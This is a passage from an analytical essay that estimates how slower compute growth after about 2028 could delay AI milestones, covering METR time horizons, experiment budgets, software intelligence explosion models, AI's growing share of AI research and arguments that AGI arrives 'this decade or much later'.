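To estimate dates, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. The time horizon at 50 percent reliability would then reach one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

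Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts. If a milestone is T months away on the current trend, and growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate after s months, the delay is

(T − s) × (1/f − 1).

A four-year delay to a milestone that the old trend would have reached one or two years into the slowdown implies that growth fell to between a fifth and a third of its old rate. Each further year of progress on the old trend then adds two to four years of delay, so requiring 80 percent reliability makes the delay much longer.

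The exact dates depend heavily on one year of OpenAI's internal forecast, because Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that compute keeps growing after 2030 at the rate OpenAI expected between 2029 and 2030. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

Calculating from the 2026 readings gives much earlier dates. A work month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)).

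| Doubling time before any slowdown | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 47 months |

If we count from May 2026, these dates range from mid-2027 to spring 2030. Even the latest is three years before the 2033 date, partly because the starting point is higher than the old trend predicted and partly because halving is a milder slowdown than OpenAI's forecast implies.

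A slowdown that starts later may hardly affect the nearer milestones. If compute growth halves two years from now, the horizon will already have reached a work month at either doubling time. A work year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away, which would take 28 months at the fast pace and 49 at the slow one without the slowdown. The slowdown would add 4 months at the fast pace and 25 at the slow one.

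None of these milestones is transformative AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is unsure whether fully automating the coding in an AI laboratory requires an 80 percent horizon of one month or of 100 years. Those are ten doublings apart, which take almost three and a half years at the four-month pace and almost seven if growth halves. Slower compute growth therefore also widens the range of dates that this uncertainty implies.

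### Did compute speed up after 2024?

If the theory is right, the horizon should have grown faster after 2024 because compute grew faster. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would have risen from GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025 to about 8 hours by the following spring, but METR measured at least 16. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would have required compute's exponential growth rate to rise by three-quarters, for example from fourfold a year to elevenfold.

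Research compute does not seem to have grown elevenfold a year. According to the figures in *Slowdown After 2028*, the largest training systems became 14 times faster between 2022 and 2024, or 3.7-fold a year, and another 11 times faster between 2024 and 2026, or 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's records of the largest single sites show some acceleration, from a doubling every nine months to one every seven, but that raises the growth rate by only 29 percent. Neither series measures research compute exactly, but an elevenfold annual increase would have been hard to miss.

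Part of the theory might still hold if there is a delay of a year or two between buying chips and training better models. In that case, the roughly sixfold growth in new AI chip capacity in 2023 could have contributed to better models in 2024 and 2025. However, that figure covers all buyers worldwide, and it is probably too high because early sales records are incomplete.

Reinforcement learning is a better explanation, since labs began scaling it up many times over in 2024 while barely increasing total training compute. In the model, nearly all of the resulting gain would appear as a sudden improvement in algorithms. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute. Kokotajlo leans towards the same view in *AI Futures Timelines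 and Takeoff Model*, partly because progress on other benchmarks also sped up. He thinks it less likely, but possible, that time horizons have begun the runaway growth that some theories predict will occur shortly before AI surpasses people at tasks of every length.

Model sizes are also evidence against an explanation based on larger training runs. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, GPT-5 was smaller than the best size for even the training compute available in 2024, yet its horizon was far longer than that of any earlier OpenAI model.

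*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's horizon, which is measured with reasoning allowed, has recently doubled about three times a year. The comparison suggests that the ability to work through a problem in steps accounts for much of the recent growth. It can't show exactly how much, because the paper uses 43 benchmarks from many fields, while METR uses software tasks.

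If so, horizons would go back to growing more slowly even if compute kept quadrupling, and a compute slowdown would slow them further. Fitting the model to data from 2024 to 2026 would attribute gains from reinforcement learning to compute, and so overestimate the effect of further compute growth. The choice of trend matters about as much as the slowdown. With Kokotajlo's settings and a purely exponential trend, AI fully automates coding in 2034, but using the recent four-month doubling time brings that forward to 2030.

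The break in the trend is also a problem for the theory, whose constant γ is inferred from steady growth in both compute and time horizon. More compute may still be necessary for sustained progress. But the theory failed to predict the largest change in the data since it was written, so its claim of exact proportionality deserves less trust than the general claim that slower compute growth slows AI.

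### When experiments slow more than training

A lab short of compute can protect its largest training runs by doing fewer experiments, as Edelman and Ho expected in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for training and 90 for experiments. Its total compute starts doubling each year instead of quadrupling, but it keeps quadrupling the compute it uses for training.

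| Year | Total | Training | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| 3 | 800 | 640 | 160 |

For three years, training runs keep quadrupling in size. Meanwhile, experimental compute grows 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second, then shrinks by a third in the third year. After that, training runs can't keep quadrupling, and the laboratory also has fewer new methods to use. People who watch only the size of training runs would notice the slowdown several years late.

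How much slower compute growth would delay AI capability depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments. The argument that it relies on them heavily is that researchers usually have more ideas than they can test, and small tests don't always show what will work in a large model. In its review of software progress, Epoch AI calls this argument suggestive but the evidence shaky.

Slower compute growth could slow algorithmic progress even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes that many past improvements in pretraining helped more at larger scale. In the earlier example, where a new method's advantage grew as the fourth root of compute, the advantage grows 1.4-fold a year if compute quadruples each year and 1.2-fold if compute doubles. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute therefore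 halves that of the advantage, the same proportionality that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derive from experimental compute.

Gains that depend on scale shrink as soon as training runs start growing more slowly, while a shortage of experiments gradually reduces the supply of new methods.

### How far capability trails compute

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argues that AI progress lags behind compute by two or three years. Labs need time to learn how to do much larger training runs, which involves building the infrastructure, avoiding failures and finding the data. Algorithmic progress also continues for a while on fixed hardware, because researchers have not yet tried everything that hardware allows. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter would expect progress to become obviously slower only by 2031 or 2032. If all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, the commenter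 guesses, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

The equation for algorithmic progress shows what that guess implies. When experimental compute stops growing, the growth rate of A falls by half after

1/(β × growth of A)

years. If algorithms have been improving threefold a year, the logarithmic growth rate is 1.1. Progress then halves after 11 months if β is 1, but after two and a half years if β is 0.36. The estimate of 0.95 for λ/β gives only the ratio, so it can't say which is closer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treat the adjustment as instantaneous because they expect it to take only months while compute is growing fast. If β is as low as the commenter's guess requires, their forecast has the slowdown arriving too early.

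Hardware for running models adds another lag. A laboratory may be able to train a very large model before it can afford to serve it to millions of people. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that machines able to easily serve models sized for 2024's training compute will not be in place until 2026.

How soon companies can offer larger models may depend on whose chips they can get. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects that in 2026 or 2027 Google and Anthropic will use Google's chips to offer all their users models of the size that 2026's training compute makes possible. He thinks OpenAI will struggle to do the same until 2029, when he expects most of the data centres that use Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems, which Nvidia announced for 2027, to be complete. By his estimates, the lag is about a year or less with Google's chips and three years with Nvidia's.

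These lags mean that some gains from hardware already installed haven't appeared yet. They also make it harder to recognise a slowdown, since models could keep improving quickly for a year or two after compute growth falls.

### Adding researchers and automation

The AI Futures Project's model also starts from METR's trend, but it includes research staff and AI's own help with research as well as compute. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the human programmers in a laboratory trying to build AGI. In 2025, the forecast for a similar milestone moved back by up to five years, to the end of 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one year of that shift to expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and about another to adding experimental compute as an input to research.

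Under the model's settings, ten times as much experimental compute increases research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as much coding labour only doubles or triples it. Experimental compute therefore provides about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. If experimental compute stops growing, research continues to speed up, but much more slowly.

One of the developers used an unreleased version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, to test what would happen if training and experimental compute both stopped growing.

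| Growth in compute stops | Automated Coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth two years earlier delays the Automated Coder by about eight more years. By 2029 the laboratory in the model has most of the compute it needs, and stopping growth takes time to affect research. Many of the model's settings are guesses, so the exact dates are unreliable, but the pattern of longer delays from earlier halts follows from treating compute as a stock that remains useful after it stops growing. A halt too late to delay the Automated Coder by much still roughly triples the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, because that stage also needs large amounts of experimental compute.

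## Could AI systems doing AI research get round the hardware limit?

Most of the delay estimates so far assume that people do the research, with some help from AI. An AI that could do all of it would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Those researchers could then improve the algorithms again. If this loop keeps speeding up without extra hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

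Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two possible outcomes. In a "foom", an improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional improvement in later research, and progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", the improvement is less than proportional and progress slows. Many people call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean only fully autonomous research or runaway growth.

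### When the loop speeds up

Each improvement increases the AI workforce, but it also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Economists compare these effects using the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed set of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers they can run. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers work on it. It therefore takes

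2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research, so the larger workforce finishes it sooner. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 2 | Time if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 8 years |
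| Fifth | 3 months | 16 years |

The threshold is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. With r = 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in the first 41 months, which no real system could achieve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect frictions to bend such growth into an S-shaped curve long before then, but say nobody knows where the curve would bend.

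### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Tom Davidson included the feedback loop in a forecast for Open Philanthropy, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. As in Cotra's framework, capability rises continuously with training compute, but Davidson added the effects of partial automation. AI that can do some of the work speeds up research on both algorithms and chips, while companies also spend more on compute. This produces more capable AI, which can take over more of the work. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations for Davidson's report. Its online version, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, lets readers change the settings.

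*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. But the forecast has hardware growing throughout, so it doesn't show what software could do alone.

### How strong is the loop?

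Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that software alone could be enough. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then estimated how far it could go with compute held constant. Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimated r by starting from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjusting it:

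| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency only | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after pretraining help too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting figure is a direct estimate of research returns, and the adjustments to it involve a lot of judgement. The capability adjustment, which is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, doubles r. Without it, the other adjustments would give an r of 0.6, well below the threshold.

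Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by giving the starting value of r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That gives a 58 percent chance that r starts above 1. Halving both ends of the range would reduce the chance to 27 percent. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compare estimates from several areas of AI and conclude that settling the question will take new experiments.

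Research would also speed up as soon as AI systems started doing the work. Davidson and Houlden estimate this initial speed-up at 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8. They give about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Three years of recent progress is roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute.

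Most of that comes from the initial jump in speed rather than from later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months, where a doubling is any gain as useful as running twice as many copies. With their central values, the first doubling after full automation takes 11 days, which is about eight times the old pace. Progress speeds up slightly over the first seven doublings, then slows as software approaches its limits. Their formula gives about 24 doublings in the first year, compared with 32 if progress had stayed at eight times the old pace.

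The threshold therefore matters less than the debate suggests. If r starts at 0.7, below the threshold, the same calculation still gives about 13 doublings in the first year, over three times the usual number. Even a feedback loop that fizzles out could produce a large burst of progress, provided the initial speed-up is real.

The time it takes to train new models doesn't necessarily rule out progress this fast. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion held when they assumed that developers use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their training runs.

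### Experiments still need chips

A more serious objection is that researchers have to test their ideas. Thirty copies thinking 30 times as fast supply 900 times as much labour, but if the laboratory has no new chips, each unit of labour gets a 900th as much compute for experiments. If experiments limit progress, as in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, the extra labour does not speed it up.

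*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) found some early evidence for this concern. Using data on computer-vision research, it estimated that deep learning depends notably more on capital, such as computers, than American science and engineering research generally does.

The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Taxis and taxi drivers have a low elasticity, because a company with 100 cars gains little by hiring its thousandth driver. If the elasticity between labour and compute is below 1, adding labour while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The table shows how 900 times as much labour changes total research effort if labour and compute start out equally important.

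| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1. They also assume that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which lowers the 30-fold gain to 15-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, and the loop would soon die out whatever r had been in the past.

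Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from a few leading AI companies. If companies spend a larger share of their budget on compute when it becomes cheaper relative to researchers, they are probably replacing researchers with compute. If the share falls, the two are probably complements.

Labour and compute appeared to be substitutes when compute was measured as a total, but complements when it was measured relative to the size of frontier models. If a laboratory's compute and its largest model both grow tenfold, the laboratory can't run any more full-size experiments than before. The right measure therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, which the companies' spending doesn't show.

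Davidson and Houlden give a reason to worry less about the need for full-size experiments. If growth in compute has not increased the number of experiments near the size of the best models, algorithms must have improved without more of these experiments. Ending the growth in compute would then slow progress in algorithms less than it seems.

AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario said that with a tenth of the compute they would make progress 40 percent more slowly, which also suggests that compute is a fairly weak bottleneck. But this is a guess about a tenfold cut, and the case that matters is 90 times more severe.

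A laboratory could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, recommends this. It also suggests a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### What AI contributes to AI research

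AI's role in AI research grew quickly in 2026, though most of the figures come from the companies. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take longer should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure is about half that threshold, if "leads" means something similar to "substantially automates".

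Anthropic has also reported that it has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. The two claims are compatible, because if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports two more measures. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. The count of lines is weak evidence of progress, since more code doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms. The comparison is more relevant because choosing experiments well saves compute.

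OpenAI's published figures mostly show how much its researchers use AI. In July, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. At $150 an hour, that would pay for four hours of human work. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth it, but they also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

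Outside tests have had less impressive results. METR studied a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of a little over 4 percent per step. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR gave six AI models an already optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, and that they made only small contributions.

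Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI research agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. If that is right, an agent's early successes on a new problem overstate how useful it will be later. But better models can also find harder improvements, so results from early 2026 don't show the limit of what agents can do.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

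Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to test whether AI progress can now accelerate by itself. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **The returns to research.** They used 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year.
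- **The gain in research effort from one more index point.** This is the least certain quantity.
- **The response of the index to algorithmic efficiency.** They estimated 6.5 from how scores rise with training compute.

One more index point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point, well below the required 15 percent.

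Even the 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and faster work by people doesn't increase research effort in proportion, because research also needs compute. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would correspond to only about 4 percent a point.

However, the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues used threefold yearly progress in algorithms, an estimate that covers only pretraining. Ho's guess for all kinds of training is tenfold. If research inputs still grow threefold, tenfold progress would raise the returns to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent a point, which the fourfold gain would pass but a twofold gain would not. But with the rapid growth in coding agents, research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would mean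 lower returns and a higher threshold.

The calculation therefore suggests that the answer is probably "not yet", but it doesn't justify a confident no. The loop also appears to be getting stronger, because the gain per point is an average over a period in which researchers went from using AI little to using it considerably. In METR's note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

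*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes the threshold for a self-sustaining loop with a number like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next, but this can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Under Davidson and Houlden's central values, with r at 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Even if r stayed at that level, it would take some 20 doublings for the pace to become twice as fast. Anthropic's failure to find a sustained twofold acceleration is therefore better evidence against a strong loop than against a weak one.

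### Faster research on a narrow front

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to transformative AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A computer can quickly check whether new code runs faster, so AI may become excellent at such work while remaining mediocre at jobs that have little good training data.

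Progress could also come in spurts. If training needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the total only falls by about half. It can't fall much further until AI can improve the other process.

Narrow progress could still earn money, which would pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this as a separate economic loop. It is slower than the software loop, and it can't get round a shortage of memory plants or chip factories, because it works by buying hardware.

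### How the loop changes the order

The loop can't start until AI can do the research, and training such an AI may take much more hardware. Davidson and Houlden assume, as a rough illustration, that it takes 10^28 FLOP, or 20 times as much as Grok 4. If the largest training run keeps quadrupling every year, it will reach that size in the second half of 2027, before the slowdown. If 10^30 FLOP is needed instead, the largest run will reach that size around the end of 2030 at the same growth rate, and by then the leading laboratories may have run out of chips to take over. A slowdown in hardware could then delay the start of the loop by years.

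Once AI can do the research, hardware growth might matter much less. Suppose transformative AI needs another 1,000-fold increase in effective compute after that.

| Conditions after AI can do the research | Time to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|
| Hardware grows 4-fold a year, algorithms improve 3-fold | 2.8 years |
| Hardware grows 1.4-fold, algorithms improve 3-fold | 4.8 years |
| Hardware grows 1.4-fold, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 2.7 years |
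| Hardware doesn't grow, Davidson and Houlden's central case | About 1 year |

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress turns a threefold yearly improvement into a ninefold one, which is enough to make up for the hardware slowdown. A doubling is also the largest increase in research effort that the earlier table allows when labour and compute are poor substitutes. However, the faster pace would have to last almost three years, and a feedback loop below the threshold slows as ideas get harder to find.

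The improvements would have to come from the algorithmic overhang. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient after AI takes over the research. They get part of this by comparing the 10^28 FLOP with the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, which is 10,000 times less. They think AI could also learn much more efficiently than a person does. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but by their count takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far less than the Chinchilla rule recommends for a network of that size. A human expert also spends only part of those 30 years studying the relevant subject.

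Davidson and Houlden say the distance to these limits is massively uncertain, and the brain may not follow Chinchilla's rule at all. There is also evidence that many past methods helped most in larger training runs, which suggests that fixed hardware couldn't deliver all of the gain. But the central case needs only a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, a small part of even Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate of the distance.

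A strong feedback loop would therefore weaken the link between a slowdown in compute and a slowdown in AI. Chip supply could limit progress for several years, until AI became good enough at research to exploit the algorithmic overhang on chips already installed. Transformative AI would then arrive after the hardware reserve had run out, and quite suddenly, as Shulman and Sandberg expected of late arrivals. With a weak loop, progress after the slowdown would depend mainly on how fast the industry could build chips and what human researchers could find.

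## Why do some forecasters say "this decade or much later"?

If AI does little to speed up its own research, a hardware slowdown around 2030 would make a breakthrough less likely in any given year after that. Some forecasters conclude that AGI will arrive either soon or after a long wait. The argument has four steps:

1. What AI can do depends on effective compute, and each tenfold increase brings a broadly similar gain.
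2. Nobody knows how many more tenfold increases AGI needs, so forecasters should spread their probability over tenfold increases instead of years.
3. Developers are getting through these increases unusually fast, at about one a year.
4. They can't keep up that pace much beyond 2030, because money, chips and researchers will all become harder to multiply.

It follows that AGI's chance of arriving in a given year is highest before the slowdown. But AGI may still be unlikely this decade, and someone who accepts the whole argument could give it a one-in-three chance by 2030.

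### Three versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness. He had distrusted forecasts that put most of the probability in one decade, because people too easily believe that they live at a special time. He changed his mind when he decided that he was uncertain about how much effective compute AGI needs, not directly about the year. Even at its fastest, Moore's law gave one to one and a half tenfold increases a decade. Aschenbrenner expected about five tenfold increases in effective compute in the four years after GPT-4, and more than ten over the whole decade.

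He thinks this pace comes from gains that developers can make only once:

- **Spending.** A million dollars for one model used to seem outrageous, and by 2030 a training cluster may cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. After that, budgets can grow little faster than the economy, at about 2 percent a year.
- **Chips.** Developers moved from general-purpose processors to GPUs, then to chips designed for transformers that calculate with much less precise numbers. By the end of the decade, AI chips will be almost completely specialised.
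- **Research.** Laboratories are hiring so many talented scientists and engineers that they will eventually run out of people to add. Aschenbrenner considers future algorithmic progress the hardest part to predict.

He writes that if all this doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, "it might be a long way out". Five to ten years from 2024 is 2029 to 2034, so even his version allows for AGI arriving in the early 2030s.

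Aschenbrenner also distinguishes this boom from an earlier compute overhang. OpenAI could go from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in about a year because it moved from a small experiment to an entire existing data centre. Since then, each new generation has needed a new, much larger cluster. On this account, developers had used up most of the idle hardware by 2020, and since then they have been using up their ability to raise budgets.

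Situational Awareness called it very likely that training compute would be 100 times GPT-4's by the end of 2027, and that forecast has held up so far. Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, and the New Carlisle data centre could support a training run five times larger than Grok 4's. These figures don't show whether that much compute is enough for AGI, which Situational Awareness defines as AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

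Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made a more cautious version of the argument in 2025, expecting growth to slow between 2028 and 2032. By his estimate, AI chips would use about 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40 percent. TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips as it did then, but would struggle to make 50 times as many. Todd also put more weight on the supply of researchers. OpenAI's staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, and the field can't keep growing at that rate for long. He considered AGI by around 2030 and a slowdown about equally likely, though he said his probability for the fast scenario moved between 30 and 80 percent from day to day.

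One of Todd's illustrations overstates the slowdown. He says that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 50 percent a year instead of threefold, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. When both triple every year, effective compute grows about 240-fold in two and a half years. If each grew 50 percent a year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, and the same increase would take just under seven years. His figure would be about right if the two combined grew 50 percent a year.

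Nesov's version, in *Slowdown After 2028*, covers only the compute used for pretraining, whose growth he expects to fall from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success first. He doesn't say how likely that success is, but he claims that if AI hasn't crossed the crucial thresholds by the time growth slows, its chance of crossing them in any given year will fall, and the wait could last decades. He also expects training text to run out at about the same time, so each later increase in compute would help less.

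The three differ most on algorithmic progress. Nesov leaves it out of his growth rates. Aschenbrenner expects it to slow after this decade but is unsure by how much. Todd expects slower compute growth to slow algorithmic progress, because researchers will be able to run fewer experiments than they otherwise would.

### A chance for every tenfold increase

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, provided that AGI hasn't arrived already. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the chance that AGI arrives within t years is

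P = 1 − 0.9^(t · log₁₀ g).

Multiplying Nesov's current rate of hardware growth by a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms gives 10.65-fold growth a year. Four years at that rate gives 4.1 tenfold increases and a 35 percent chance of AGI.

Suppose AGI has not arrived after those four years, and hardware growth falls to 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, algorithms improve only 1.34-fold a year and effective compute grows 1.87-fold.

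| After the first four years | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of AGI each year | Chance over the next ten years | Wait for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 10.65x | 10% | 66% | 6 years |
| Only hardware slows | 4.2x | 6% | 48% | 11 years |
| Hardware and algorithms both slow | 1.87x | 3% | 25% | 24 years |

If only hardware progress slows, AGI has, as of the start of the forecast, a 35 percent chance of arriving in the first four years and a 31 percent chance of arriving in the following ten, so "this decade or much later" is a poor description. If algorithmic progress slows too, the chance for those ten years falls to 16 percent, leaving a 49 percent chance that AGI arrives later or never. Two people can therefore agree about chips, budgets and the difficulty of AGI but disagree about the 2030s because only one of them thinks algorithmic progress depends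 on growing compute.

The evidence on that question is mixed. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and many past methods helped most in larger training runs. Both facts favour the lower figure. But time horizons grew faster after 2024 without a matching acceleration in compute, which favours the higher one. A forecaster could reasonably choose a number between 25 and 48 percent.

The 10 percent is arbitrary, and changing it affects the conclusion. With a 20 percent chance per tenfold increase, AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving in the first four years. If it doesn't, it still has a 46 percent chance of arriving in the next ten years, even when progress in both hardware and algorithms slows. A long wait is likely only if AGI is still many tenfold increases away.

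The model also assumes that algorithmic gains keep multiplying at the same rate over many orders of magnitude. One critic of Todd's estimates doubted this, because some improvements help only with particular abilities or rely on data that runs short at larger scales. The critic thought gains of perhaps 1.5-fold a year would last. With that figure, the chance of AGI is 26 percent in the first four years and, if only hardware then slows, 29 percent in the next ten. The slowdown still cuts the yearly chance by more than half, though progress before it was already slower than in the original model.

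### Would the yearly chance really fall that far?

The sharp drop in the model comes from assuming that growth falls overnight to the rate Nesov expects if budgets stop rising. Epoch AI's work on lead times points to a more gradual slowdown, in which a trillion-dollar cluster is still built, but later. If the growth rate of effective compute falls steadily from 10.65-fold to 1.87-fold over ten years, AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in that time, twice the chance after an immediate drop.

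Funding may also continue, in which case the leading laboratories' compute could grow about as fast as the world's total chip capacity, which has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Even if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the ten-year chance would be 54 percent. A long, quiet period after 2030 would require budgets to stop growing and algorithmic progress to depend heavily on compute.

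The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, and forecasters have set it too early before. In 2020, Cotra forecast that the fastest growth in spending would end around 2025, but it didn't. Nesov's and Todd's dates are based on better information about chip factories and company finances, so they may be more accurate. But the same kind of argument would earlier have pointed to the early 2020s, which is a reason not to treat 2030 as a firm deadline.

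Another objection is that AGI may require an insight that doesn't depend on compute, such as the brain-like method that Byrnes expects. We can represent this view in the model by adding a 2 percent chance each year that somebody finds such an insight, however fast compute is growing. In the slowest case in the table, the chance of AGI over the ten years then rises from 25 to 39 percent.

Sarma and colleagues describe a broad group of experts who expect AGI to need more than scaling. Some think targeted improvements to neural networks will be enough and expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others think it will take a more radical change of method and expect it in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun has said that human-level AI will take several years "if not a decade", and possibly much longer. None of these people has much reason to expect the yearly chance of AGI to peak before 2030. Todd would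 answer that a slowdown also makes new methods harder to find, which is plausible for methods that researchers discover by trial and error on large clusters, but less so for ideas from neuroscience.

### What a slowdown would reveal

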